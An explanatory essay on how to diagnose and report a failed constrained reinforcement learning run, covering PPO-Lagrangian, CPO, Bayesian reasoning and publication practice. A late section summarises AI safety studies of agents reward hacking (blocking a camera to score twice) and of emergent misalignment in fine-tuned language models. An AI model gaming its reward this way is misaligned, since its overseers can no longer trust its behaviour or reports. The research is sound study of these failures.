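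The multiplier's starting value can matter too. Belouadah and colleagues compared four starting values for PPO-Lagrangian and for their own method, CSPO. In CSPO, the policy update uses this multiplier while cost is above the limit:

effective multiplier = λ + α × w × (cost − d)

The researcher chooses α, between 0 and 1. The weight w is small where a slight change in the policy alters cost a lot, which helps avoid overshooting. The extra term acts immediately, so the method depends less on how quickly λ builds up.

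Belouadah and colleagues report that CSPO ended with similar return and cost for starting values from 0.001 to 0.05, but became too cautious at 0.1. PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive, as high starting values often made it too cautious and low ones could cause long violations or swings in cost. This comparison comes from the developers of one of the two methods, who show training curves but no numerical measure of sensitivity. They also chose α separately for navigation and walking tasks.

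PPO-Lagrangian may become less sensitive to its multiplier's starting value with longer training or a rescaled policy update. Spoor and colleagues started the multiplier at 1, ten times the value that made CSPO too cautious, and got a return of 22.8 on Goal with a limit of 25. Belouadah and colleagues started it at 0.001 in their main comparison and got 21.8. In the example run, starting at 1 instead of 0 would have made roughly the first 36 of the multiplier's 100 updates unnecessary. But an agent penalized strongly from the start may never learn the task.

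### A negative result with better support

CRAX also reports a negative result with much better support than the example run. Using ten seeds per task, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO-Sauté, the version of PPO that tracks a remaining cost allowance, met the limit on three of the eight tasks (38%) at the easiest level, two (25%) at the middle level and one (12%) at the hardest.

Even those six passes overstate the method's success, because ordinary PPO also passed in three of them. The other three were all on Reach, one at each level. The 18 failures missed the limit by a wide margin, and the lowest average cost among them was 35.1. The limits were feasible, because at least one other method met the limit on every task at every level.

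The pattern of passes and failures also makes sense given how the method works. In the original Sauté formulation, the agent's remaining allowance changes at every step:

new allowance = (old allowance − cost of the step) / discount

Dividing by a discount below 1 makes any unused allowance grow. At a discount of 0.99, it grows by about 1% per step, which compounds to a factor of about 7 over 200 steps and 23,000 over 1,000 steps. On a long task, an agent that commits few violations early on can soon commit almost any number without exceeding its allowance. If CRAX's code follows this formula, the growth factor should predict where the method fails to enforce the limit. The table compares this factor with the costs Tomilin and colleagues measured at different discounts.

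| Task | Steps per episode | Discount | Growth of unused allowance | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 200 | 0.999 | 1.2 times | 11.4 |
| Goal | 1,000 | 0.999 | 2.7 times | 0.2 |
| Push | 2,000 | 0.999 | 7.4 times | 4.0 |
| Reach | 200 | 0.99 | 7.5 times | 12.1 |
| Goal | 1,000 | 0.99 | 23,000 times | 93.6 |
| Reach | 200 | 0.95 | 29,000 times | 102.2 |
| Push | 2,000 | 0.99 | over 500 million times | 48.4 |

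The method met the limit in all four cases where the allowance grew less than tenfold and exceeded it in the other three. It also exceeded the limit on Goal and Push at a discount of 0.95, where the allowance grew even more. Reach has the shortest episodes in the benchmark, which would explain why it was the only task where the method's safety mechanism seemed to determine whether it met the limit.

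This suggests that the default discount caused many of the 18 failures. Raising the discount brought cost within the limit, but reward then fell below zero on both Goal and Push. None of the PPO-Sauté settings that Tomilin and colleagues tried met the limit with a positive reward on either task.

But they tried only five settings, with three seeds each and no discount between 0.99 and 0.999. They also left PPO-Sauté out of the sweep that included the clip, which had tripled PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Push. There is strong evidence that PPO-Sauté fails on most CRAX tasks at its default settings, and moderate evidence that changing its safety settings isn't enough to fix this on Goal and Push. These results don't rule out that a remaining-allowance method could work on those two tasks.

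### The dispute over constrained policy optimisation

Researchers have argued for longer about whether constrained policy optimisation (CPO) works. Achiam and colleagues introduced it in 2017 with a guarantee that every update would nearly satisfy the constraint, and it did better in their experiments than a method that learns a multiplier. As Belouadah and colleagues describe it, each update uses linear predictions of how reward and cost will change with the policy. Among the small steps whose predicted cost is within the limit, CPO picks the one with the most predicted reward. If no such step exists, it ignores reward and takes the step that reduces predicted cost fastest.

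Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, a benchmark that includes CPO, describe its guarantee as covering the worst-case violation. The 2017 bound for one exact update is:

discounted cost of new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits the size of the step, γ is the discount factor, and ε (unrelated to PPO's clip) is the largest expected change in discounted cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. With the common values of 0.01 for δ and 0.99 for γ, the last term is about 1,400 × ε. If ε is 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140, but a robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted cost of only 100. So even when the guarantee holds, it can be almost useless for predicting whether a trained agent will keep to a limit of 25.

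In 2019, Ray and colleagues tested CPO in 18 Safety Gym environments, with three seeds in each. CPO exceeded the limit in nearly all of them, which they blamed on approximation errors in its updates. Three seeds are too few to judge one environment, but a consistent result across 18 is hard to attribute to luck. However, all 18 tests used the same code, so the results don't rule out an implementation failure.

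Later results from separate code are milder. Belouadah and colleagues ran CPO from the OmniSafe library with five seeds per task and a limit of 25. The table compares CPO with PPO-Lagrangian.

| Task | Cost, CPO | Cost, PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 18.3 | 25.5 |
| Hopper Velocity | 28.1 | 22.6 |
| Point Goal | 26.9 | 22.0 |
| Car Goal | 27.4 | 26.8 |
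| Point Button | 25.0 | 24.1 |
| Car Button | 33.3 | 25.8 |

CPO exceeded the limit on four of these tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on three, so their pass counts are nearly the same. On Hopper, CPO earned a return of 1,639 compared with PPO-Lagrangian's 607, but it exceeded the limit. CPO exceeded the limit by a large margin only on Car Button.

Errors in CPO's cost forecasts could explain a small, steady excess. Suppose the forecasts are always 2 too low. A policy with a cost of 27 then takes a step that is forecast to bring it to 25, but its cost stays at 27. CPO carries no multiplier from one update to the next, so no correction builds up. If this explanation is right, smaller steps should reduce the excess, because linear forecasts are more accurate over short distances.

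The 2017 claim and the later results conflict less than they seem to. "Constrained Policy Optimization" promised near-satisfaction of constraints, while Safety Gym tested something closer to strict satisfaction. A cost of 27 under a limit of 25 nearly satisfies the constraint but fails a strict safety metric. Training to a limit of 22 might be enough to make CPO pass on some of these tasks. The evidence supports the narrow claim that CPO often ends somewhat above its limit on navigation tasks, but not the claim that it fails to control cost.

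### Conditions for claiming a method failure

A claim that a method has failed needs all of the following:

- **Scope.** The researcher states the task, the cost limit, the training budget and the settings tried.
- **A useful policy within the limit.** A script or another method has met the limit on the same task while earning a reasonable reward.
- **Working code.** The same code passes a positive control. A second implementation that fails in the same way makes the claim much stronger.
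- **A fair search.** The search includes the ordinary learning settings, and competing methods get the same amount of tuning. The best value shouldn't be at the end of the range. In the CRAX sweep, 0.1 was the lowest clip tried, so an even lower one might do better.
- **New seeds at the best setting.** Their average cost exceeds the limit by more than seed and evaluation noise can explain.
- **A failure the mechanism predicts.** The researcher can say which part of the method causes the failure, and changing that part changes the result as expected.

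The last condition is the hardest to meet and the most useful for telling a method failure from an undiscovered bug or a poor setting. For PPO-Lagrangian, a method failure would look like the earlier two-route example, with cost jumping from one side of the limit to the other while the multiplier hovers around one value. Training for longer wouldn't stop the jumps, and a lower learning rate for the multiplier would only make them less frequent.

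The example run is very different, because its cost never reached the limit. The researcher would need evidence from other runs to show that PPO-Lagrangian is at fault.

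## Weighing the explanations and choosing the next test

To predict that the example run would pass, the researcher had to assume that PPO-Lagrangian works, the code was correct, the settings were suitable, 2 million steps were enough, and 20 episodes would measure cost well enough. The run failed, so at least one of these assumptions is probably false, but the researcher can't tell which from the failure alone.

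### The Duhem-Quine problem

Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces it to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that physicists always test a hypothesis together with other assumptions, including ones about how their instruments work. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge.

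The philosopher Gillies writes the logic out as a short schema, using Newton's theory and its background assumptions. For the example run it would be:

- If the method, code, settings, budget and metric are all sound, the run passes.
- The run doesn't pass.
- Therefore, at least one of the five is unsound.

Two cases from astronomy show that no simple rule identifies whether a theory or another assumption is wrong. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also didn't fit the theory, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

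Blaming a background assumption was reasonable both times. Astronomers could settle the matter because each new assumption led to a prediction of its own, which they could check with a telescope. Similarly, the claim that the settings were bad becomes testable once the researcher names better settings and predicts the cost they should produce.

Quine held that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs, and that they usually prefer the change that disturbs the fewest. A researcher who invented the method will therefore probably blame a negative result on the settings, while one promoting a rival will probably blame the method. Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists often treat rescuing a belief this way as a flaw in human reasoning, but that it can also lead to discoveries, as it did with Neptune.

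### The Bayesian answer and the objections to it

A Bayesian divides the blame using probabilities. Each explanation starts with some degree of belief, and the researcher multiplies it by the probability that the explanation gave to the observed result:

new belief = old belief × probability of the result under that explanation / sum of these products over all explanations

*Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (Mayo, 1997) examines the standard example, which Jon Dorling published in 1979. Newton's theory, together with the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter, gave the wrong value for the Moon's acceleration. Dorling imagines a scientist who initially assigns probability 0.9 to Newton's theory and, independently, 0.6 to the tidal assumption. The observed value has probability zero if both are true, a tiny probability ε if the tidal assumption is true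 but Newton's theory is false, and 50ε if the tidal assumption is false.

total = 0.1 × 0.6 × ε + 0.4 × 50ε = 20.06ε

belief in Newton = 0.9 × 0.4 × 50ε / 20.06ε ≈ 0.897

belief in the tidal assumption = 0.1 × 0.6 × ε / 20.06ε ≈ 0.003

Nearly all the blame falls on the tidal assumption. But Mayo points out that a scientist whose beliefs about the two hypotheses were swapped would blame Newton's theory instead. The calculation shows how someone with those beliefs should react, but it can't show that the beliefs were justified.

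This objection applies to the factor of 50 as well as the starting beliefs. If the scientist starts with a probability of 0.6 for Newton's theory and 0.9 for the tidal assumption, but keeps the factor of 50, Newton's theory ends at 0.56 and the tidal assumption at 0.07. The result still counts mostly against the tidal assumption. To reverse that conclusion, the factor of 50 also has to favor the tidal assumption over Newton's theory.

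In reinforcement learning, a researcher can sometimes measure factors like that one. To estimate how often a positive control passes despite a bug, they can plant 20 different bugs in separate copies of the code and count how many copies pass. Planted bugs may be easier to catch than real ones, but the count is still better than a guess.

Mayo also objects that the calculation needs a probability for the result under every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. She proposes testing each assumption separately, with a test that would probably expose an error if there were one, so that how strongly anyone believes the main theory doesn't matter. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) similarly argues that background assumptions can be tested in their own right, and that an account based on such tests handles Duhem's problem as well as the Bayesian account does.

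I think the two approaches conflict less in a laboratory than on paper.

 A control is the kind of separate test that Mayo asks for, and the Bayesian calculation helps in deciding which test to run next.

### Four explanations for the example run

The beliefs and probabilities below are invented. "Fails at these settings" covers both tuning failure and method failure, since results from one setting can't distinguish them. The last explanation is that the setup usually passes, but this seed or these evaluation episodes were unlucky. If more than one explanation applies, the researcher counts the one whose fix would be enough on its own.

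| Explanation | Starting belief | Chance that the run fails | Chance that a positive control passes | Chance that a doubled run stays flat above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation fault | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Too little training | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Fails at these settings | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Works, but unlucky or mismeasured | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

For the failed run, the products are 0.27, 0.27, 0.19 and 0.04, which add up to 0.77. Dividing each by 0.77 gives the new beliefs. Suppose the researcher then runs a positive control, which passes, and trains the example run to 4 million steps, where its cost is still flat and above 25.

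| Explanation | Start | After the failed run | After the control passes | After the flat doubled run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation fault | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Too little training | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Fails at these settings | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Works, but unlucky or mismeasured | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The failed run makes bad luck less likely but hardly separates the other three explanations, because a failure was expected under all three. The control more than halves the probability of a fault, but that probability rises again after the doubled run, because a fault that the control didn't detect would also keep cost flat.

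Researchers with different starting beliefs would reach different conclusions. In this table, the four numbers in each set are for fault, too little training, settings and luck, in that order.

| Researcher's situation | Starting beliefs | Beliefs after all three results |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.18, 0.13, 0.64, 0.04 |
| New, untested code | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.53, 0.13, 0.31, 0.02 |
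| Suspiciously short training | 0.15, 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.13, 0.39, 0.46, 0.02 |
| Setup that others have used successfully | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.06, 0.09, 0.64, 0.21 |

In every row, the probability of bad luck falls sharply and the probability of bad settings at least doubles. But bad settings aren't always the most likely explanation, and the researcher with untested code should still be looking for a bug.

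Together, the three results multiply the odds of bad settings against a fault by about 3.6, against too little training by 4.8, and against luck by 14. These factors follow from the probabilities in the first table and don't depend on what the researcher believed beforehand. Bad settings are therefore the most likely explanation unless the researcher initially favored another one by more than its factor, for example by thinking a fault was more than 3.6 times as likely as bad settings.

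The probabilities are easier to dispute. The 0.2 for a flat doubled run is probably too low for the example run, because its multiplier climbs so slowly. If the multiplier needs to reach 2.5, as assumed earlier, cost would fall only from 31 to about 28 in another 2 million steps, a difference too small to detect with two evaluations of 20 episodes. Raising the 0.2 to 0.6 makes too little training (0.39) and bad settings (0.41) almost equally likely.

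The control could also be weaker than assumed. If the most likely bugs are in the new task's cost function, which the control doesn't use, a faulty program might pass the control 80% of the time. A fault would then be the leading explanation, with a probability of 0.45.

Explanations the researcher hasn't considered can matter just as much. Suppose the researcher assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to "something else", and the actual cause is one that gave each of the three results a probability of 0.9. The probability of "something else" would rise to 0.23, above the 0.18 for an implementation fault. But the researcher can't do this calculation in advance, because nobody knows how probable the results would be under an unknown cause.

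Each of these results is equally likely under tuning failure and method failure, so only a sweep over other settings can separate the two. If a tenth of all settings would pass, 20 random ones would all fail about 12% of the time, whereas a method failure makes 20 failures almost certain. Twenty failures therefore multiply the odds of method failure against tuning failure by about 8. They aren't evidence against a bug or an impossible limit, which would also make every setting fail, so the researcher has to check for those separately.

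### An order for the tests

A useful test is cheap, and the leading explanations disagree about how it will turn out. For the example run, a sensible order is:

| Test | Cost, in runs of 2 million steps | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 200 more evaluation episodes | 0.1 | Whether checkpoint 10 fails at all |
| Log checks and scripted controls | Almost nothing | Implementation fault |
| Doubling the run | 1 | Too little training |
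| Two more seeds | 2 | Bad luck |
| Sweep of 20 settings at 4 million steps each | 40 | Tuning failure or method failure |

The evaluation episodes come first because checkpoint 10's interval still includes the limit, so there may be no failure to explain. Checking the code comes before any further training, since a bug would spoil every later run.

Doubling the run and training a second seed each cost 2 million steps, so they compete directly. One way to compare them is to ask how often the leading explanation would be the true one after each test. For each possible outcome, the researcher takes the largest product of belief and probability, then adds these up. After the control has passed, the calculation is:

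doubled run: 0.322 × 0.9 + 0.458 × 0.8 ≈ 0.66

second seed: 0.458 × 0.9 + 0.068 × 0.8 ≈ 0.47

Without another test, choosing the leading explanation would be right 46% of the time. Running a second seed barely improves on that, because we would expect it to fail too if the cause were a fault, too little training or bad settings. Doubling the length of the run is a much better test, though it requires a precise definition of "flat" and enough episodes to detect it.

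A second seed is a better choice than doubling the run, however, when others have used the setup successfully. With the starting beliefs from the last row of the earlier table, and only the failed run as evidence, the leading explanation would be right 59% of the time after a second seed and 54% after a doubled run. A second seed is also better if cost has already crossed the limit and is swinging around it, because the multiplier has then finished its first climb. It can also run at the same time as other jobs, while an extension has to wait for the original run to finish.

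The compute needed for a full positive control can justify changing the order of the tests. Reproducing the published Ant Velocity result takes 10 million steps, five times as many as the example run. Ideally, a laboratory should do this once for each version of its code, before anything fails. If it hasn't, and the quick checks find nothing, it may be better to double the length of the run first. If cost then falls below the limit and stays there on fresh episodes, the researcher can skip the control. If cost stays flat, a fault becomes the most probable explanation, at 0.48, and the control is worth running.

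More seeds come before the sweep because any claim about the setup needs them, and because the sweep's 20 long runs would be wasted if the result came from one unlucky seed. But the probability that luck explains the result fell to 0.04 after the doubled run stayed flat, so a researcher who only wants to find the cause could reasonably go straight to the sweep, starting with a few settings chosen to test a specific idea. Someone who only has to decide whether to install checkpoint 10 in a robot can stop after the evaluation episodes.

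### Diagnoses that make predictions

*FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much of this work. A language model designs reinforcement learning runs, examines how they fail, and proposes what to try next. Each diagnosis must include a competing explanation, the component to change, the expected effect of that change, and a result that would count against the diagnosis.

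For the example run, a diagnosis in this form might be that the multiplier rises too slowly, with the competing explanation that the penalty never reaches the policy. To test this, the researcher changes only the multiplier's learning rate, raising it from 0.001 to 0.01. If the diagnosis is right, the multiplier should pass 2.5 within about ten updates, and cost should reach the limit well before 2 million steps. If the multiplier rises past 5 and cost follows the same curve as before, the diagnosis is wrong, and the researcher should check the policy update next.

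Before interpreting a comparison, FARL checks that the requested settings ran. If a revision didn't change the settings that ran, the question remains open. The check is useful for people too, because a mistyped setting that the program ignores looks the same as a setting that has no effect.

Jin and colleagues describe a diagnosis that failed. A simulated robot hand had to pick up an object and carry it to a target. After one round of training, the average success rate was 41%, with a standard deviation of about 51 percentage points between seeds. The language model suggested that simpler observations would help the hand carry the object, so the system removed 7 of the 111 inputs and kept everything else the same. The hand then carried the object in 38% of attempts, compared with 60% with all 111 inputs.

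In the next round, new settings for the learning algorithm raised final success to 91% with the reduced inputs and 97% with the full set, so the settings had been a much bigger problem than the inputs. FARL had kept both versions available, which was wise because the earlier 22-point gap was weak evidence. With three seeds each and a standard deviation of 51 points, the standard error of an unpaired difference would be about 42 points.

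FARL also sets a low standard for supporting a prediction. It accepts as few as two pairs of runs with matching seeds, as long as the average difference and most of the pairs favour the change. With two pairs, a change that had no effect would meet this standard a quarter of the time. With three pairs, only two have to favour the change, and it would meet the standard about 42% of the time if the differences were normally distributed. Jin and colleagues warn that labels such as "supported" are "not posterior probabilities". The labels are adequate for a search that will test the same component again, but not for a published claim.

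The system ranks possible tests by how well they distinguish between explanations, then by how many explanations they address, and uses the amount of computation they need only to break ties. That makes sense with a large computing budget. Its search on the hand task used 408 million training steps, and another on a four-legged robot used 1.9 billion. A researcher who has only enough computing time for five more runs has to give computation more weight.

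Longer runs changed which design looked better on a task where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and leave. One design succeeded 80% of the time after 75,000 steps but only 5% after 300,000. Another started at 8% and was close to 100% by 150,000 steps. Each figure is an average over five seeds, so a researcher who stopped early would have been fairly confident in the wrong design.

The diagnoses' contribution is harder to judge. When Jin and colleagues removed the detailed evidence and the memory of past experiments, the search no longer found a design that could complete the door task. But they removed several things at once and compared the result with a design that the full system had already selected. None of the tasks had a separate cost limit.

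### Verma's six causes

Verma, whose guide covers reinforcement learning for language models, argues that almost nothing people blame on the algorithm is the algorithm's fault. He lists six other causes, each with a quick test, and recommends going through all of them before adjusting any settings. Most have a rough counterpart in the example run:

| Cause | Warning sign | Example run |
|---|---|---|
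| Data | The untrained model solves almost none or almost all of the problems | Cost started well above the limit, so there were violations to learn from |
| Reward | Training reward rises while the real measure of success falls | The researcher needs the training log to check |
| Evaluation or reporting | The result depends on how it was measured, or is smaller than the noise | Possible, with one seed and 20 episodes |
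| Connections between programs | Reward stays flat and there is no error message | Unlikely to be total, since cost fell from 58 to 31 |
| Infrastructure | A healthy run suddenly dies | No |
| Configuration | The run crashes at once | No |

These checks take minutes and would catch many of the worst faults. But they would miss the most plausible problem with the example run, because a multiplier that rises too slowly doesn't crash anything or flatten the curve, and none of the checks tests for too little training.

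Verma also recommends changing one thing per run and recording what changed, what went wrong and what fixed it. He illustrates this with six attempts to train a model to repair software. In the first, the model's outputs became nearly identical within 30 steps. Fixing that exposed a problem with the reward signal, followed by a bias related to answer length, overfitting to a small set of problems, and a badly chosen learning-rate schedule. The sixth attempt was stable but stopped improving, which he attributes to the problems being too hard for a model of that size.

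A run can therefore have several faults, each hiding the next, and a calculation based on a single cause will only identify the next one to fix. The series also fits poorly with his claim about algorithms. He attributes the first collapse to the algorithm's rule for limiting updates. The repair replaced that rule but also added a second penalty, so, as he acknowledges, it wasn't a controlled test of either change.

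His record comes from one person's language-model projects on one or a few GPUs, and he doesn't count how often each cause occurred. He mostly used algorithms that other groups had already shown to work. For those algorithms and for PPO-Lagrangian, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the method itself is unlikely to be at fault, but that assumption isn't justified for a method nobody else has tried.

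## Reporting a small negative result

If the researcher can't run any of these tests, publishing the example run as it stands could still be useful to others, provided the researcher claims no more than one seed, one configuration and 20 episodes per checkpoint can support.

### Four wordings for one run

| Claim about | Wording | Support from the example run | What the researcher would still need |
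|---|---|---|---|
| The measurement | "Checkpoint 10 exceeded the limit on these 20 episodes" | Full | Nothing, if the evaluation code counts cost correctly |
| The checkpoint | "Checkpoint 10 exceeds the limit" | Not enough, because its interval includes 25 | About 200 episodes, if the mean stays near 31 |
| The setup | "This setup usually exceeds the limit" | Weak | Five new seeds that all fail |
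| The method | "PPO-Lagrangian does not work" | Almost none | All the conditions for claiming a method failure |

Changing "exceeded" to "exceeds" turns a record of 20 episodes into a prediction about every future episode. The researcher can make that prediction for the first seven checkpoints, whose intervals lie entirely above 25, but not for the last three.

Even a result that met all the conditions in the last row would support only a narrower claim that specifies the task, limit, budget and settings tried.

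"All ten checkpoints failed" is accurate about the measurements, but readers can easily mistake it for ten separate failures. "All ten checkpoints of one run failed" avoids that misreading.

### Two published reports

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) describes a small experiment in mostly careful wording. MONA is a training method meant to stop agents from cheating through multi-step plans. The agent looks only a short way ahead, and an overseer with more foresight scores its actions. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, an agent can cheat by blocking a camera and then scoring twice. In the original researchers' released results, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

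Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, enough for about 30 full-length episodes, whereas the original experiments used around a million steps.

Heath calls these runs reduced-budget pilots and describes the result as "consistent with under-optimization rather than re-emergent hacking". This description adds little to what was measured, beyond giving too little training as the likely cause. But Heath also writes that learned approval "can preserve safety", which is a claim about the setup. An agent that rarely manages the honest task may not have learned to cheat yet. Supporting the stronger claim would require a control showing that ordinary reinforcement learning does learn to cheat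 within 1,536 steps. The 91.5% figure isn't such a control, because it comes from the original experiments.

The second report concerns emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* describes an attempt to reproduce this in a model with 32 billion parameters. To save memory, the experiment used QLoRA, which compresses the model's weights to 4 bits and trains only a small add-on called an adapter. An automatic judge rated 18% of the answers as misaligned, compared with 12% for a model trained on secure code and 3% for the original model before fine-tuning.

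Over half the answers from both trained models were computer code, even when the question had nothing to do with programming. When the author removed those answers, the gap between the two models largely disappeared.

The post's title states that QLoRA "Produces Code Mode Collapse, Not Emergent Misalignment", which is a claim about a method. In the text, the author accepts that the failure "doesn't falsify the paper's claim", but concludes that compression and the adapter's rank (its size) influence the effect, although the experiment varied neither. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect with an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, whereas the replication used rank 32. That work used different training data, so it doesn't rule out the adapter's rank as the cause of the failure, but it makes that explanation unlikely.

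The author collected 2,125 answers per model and doesn't report the number of seeds. A sample that large measures each trained model precisely, but it can't show what another training run would have produced. The results support a narrower title, such as "One QLoRA replication mostly produced code".

In *Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2*, the same author dropped the compression but also changed the model and the training data, so the new run couldn't show whether compression mattered. None of its 40 answers was misaligned. The author cites another replication that found an average misalignment rate of 0.68% across nine models. At that rate, a set of 40 answers would contain no misaligned answers 76% of the time. The author also acknowledges that earlier work found this model family the most resistant to the effect.

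A further run used the wrong model's chat formatting in its training data. Training still appeared to work, but the author had to correct the data and start again. If the author had published the run before noticing the error, it could have become another failed replication.

Less formal reports sometimes have better wording. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* describes an independent researcher's search for a pattern that language models might use to multiply numbers. The researcher found a candidate but "couldn't find significant impact" when testing whether the model depended on it. That phrase describes the result of this search and leaves open the possibility that a better search would succeed. Some readers complained that "failed" was the wrong word for results that still show something, so the researcher called the next batch "minor".

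### A model results paragraph

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a replication team, recommends that when nobody can explain a failure, the team simply state what it did, what else it tried, and that the cause and implications are unknown.

The paragraph below follows that pattern for the example run. It assumes that the researcher decided before training to use the last checkpoint, and ran the two scripted evaluation controls but did not run a positive control for the training code.

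> In one run of PPO-Lagrangian (one seed, 2 million steps), the final checkpoint had a mean cost of 31 over 20 evaluation episodes, which exceeded the limit of 25 by 6 (95% interval −3.4 to 15.4). This interval covers variation between episodes but not between seeds. All ten checkpoints, each evaluated over 20 episodes, had mean costs above 25, and the intervals for the first seven excluded 25. The run used one configuration, with the multiplier starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the multiplier was still rising at the end. In evaluation, a scripted robot in a clear area had a cost of 0 and one parked in a hazard had a cost of 1,000, as expected. The training code has not been tested with a positive control. Possible explanations include evaluation noise, an unlucky seed, a fault in the training code, too little training, unsuitable settings, a limit that no useful policy can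 meet, and a failure of the method on this task.

If another 200 episodes gave an interval entirely above 25, the researcher could change the first claim to "the final checkpoint exceeds the limit" and remove evaluation noise from the list of possible explanations, but the rest of the paragraph would stay the same.

Many people will see only the title, so it needs the same care. "A PPO-Lagrangian run above its cost limit after 2 million steps" is dull but accurate.

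### What a reader needs in order to reuse the result

A reader may want to repeat the run, extend it, or combine it with other runs. For that, the researcher should publish:

- The exact version of the code, simulator and libraries, with the settings that the program logged. A complete command is a compact way to give many of these. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which introduces another safe reinforcement learning method, prints a benchmark command that includes the tasks, algorithms, training steps, number of seeds and cost limit.
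- Reward, cost and the multiplier at every update. With these, a reader can check the multiplier's arithmetic and judge whether cost was still falling, which the ten evaluation means can't show.
- The cost of every evaluation episode, and how the evaluation chose actions and starting positions. Tetteh and Fleming list the scenario seeds for one of their simulators, and advise anyone repeating their work to compare averages and intervals rather than individual training curves.
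- The rule for choosing the checkpoint, and whether the researcher set it before seeing any costs.
- The training budget beside published ones. The benchmark command in *SB-TRPO* trains for 20 million steps in batches of 20,000, which makes 1,000 batches of the size that the example run used 100 of. It also sets the cost limit to 0, so its results aren't a direct comparison for a limit of 25.
- Every run of the setup, including crashed and abandoned ones, and every setting tried.
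- Any decision made after seeing the data, and any known fault in the code.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) handles the last item unusually well. The study tested whether agents neglect a task when they can trigger part of their reward directly. Metoyer lists 13 corrections and labels everything in the theory section except one calculation as done after the experiments. Metoyer also discloses that the code missed every door the agents opened during the first episode in each of its 16 parallel environments, so readers can judge whether that fault could have affected the results.

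### Whether to publish at all

In *Position*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue for publishing negative results in machine learning. They say that a literature of mostly successes is biased and that researchers waste computing time on ideas others have already found not to work.

This bias can be large. Suppose a setup fails on 80% of seeds and 20 groups each train it once. About four runs will pass. If only those four groups publish, a reader will see four passes in four runs and calculate a 95% interval for the pass rate of 40% to 100%, which excludes the true rate of 20%.

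Karl and colleagues also point to negative results that led to progress. In 1994, Bengio and others showed why a type of neural network had trouble learning from long sequences, and this led to a design that solved much of the problem. Later, researchers found that tiny changes to an image could make a network misclassify it, which started a new field of research. These examples strongly support publishing failures that have been analysed in depth, but give weaker support for publishing a single unexplained run. Karl and colleagues themselves want reviewers to consider how well a paper explains its negative result.

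The case against publishing is that a weak test can discredit a good method. Suppose half of all new methods work, and a working method still fails a hasty single-seed test 40% of the time because of bugs, short training, poor settings or bad luck. If methods that don't work always fail, about 29% of the reported failures will be of methods that work. Readers who conclude from each report that the method does not work will abandon these methods too. Something similar may have happened to constrained policy optimisation, since later code gave milder results.

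Bugs make small negative results even harder to interpret. In the forum discussion *Where are the AI safety replications*, a researcher who reimplemented earlier work says that many AI safety papers have important bugs that mostly go unnoticed. That is one person's experience, but small negative reports probably have at least as many bugs, because fewer people will check them.

Karl and colleagues consider this objection and reply that positive results can also depend on lucky settings or carefully chosen data. They cite a review that found that the winning margin in several machine learning competitions was smaller than the evaluation noise. The reply is only partly convincing, because a confirmed pass at one lucky setting shows that at least one setting works, while a failure at one unlucky setting reveals little about the others. Their definition of a negative result makes this problem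 worse, because it includes any failure to show a significant improvement. A comparison with three seeds per method would often count as negative even if the new method were much better.

On balance, the example run is worth publishing with its data as a record of one run, but not as a finding about PPO-Lagrangian. Most of the possible harm comes from readers who treat a measurement as a verdict on the method. Careful wording reduces that risk but can't remove it, because people who cite the report may shorten it to "PPO-Lagrangian failed".

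### Registration and pooling

Registering a study means recording its predictions and pass criterion before training. This makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result and stops researchers from choosing a criterion that produces the verdict they want.

Metoyer registered predictions, statistical tests and scoring programs for each round of experiments. From the third round on, Metoyer also published a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits it. A reader can check that the released file matches the published hash, but the hash can't prove when Metoyer wrote the file. Metoyer acknowledges this weakness. Posting the hash on a public site before training would have fixed it. Nine of the 23 hypotheses were unsupported, and Metoyer reports them all.

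Registration doesn't catch bugs or make a small study more powerful. In one of Metoyer's comparisons, 11 of 20 agents solved the task when they couldn't trigger their own reward, but only 1 of 20 solved it when they could. In a registered study with a single seed of each, there would have been about a 43% chance that both agents failed and the difference was missed.

Karl and colleagues note that registration hasn't become common in machine learning, partly because researchers change their plans so quickly. They suggest a version for conferences, in which reviewers first judge the idea and the experimental design without seeing the results. The authors add the results afterwards, and reviewers check the full paper before making a final decision.

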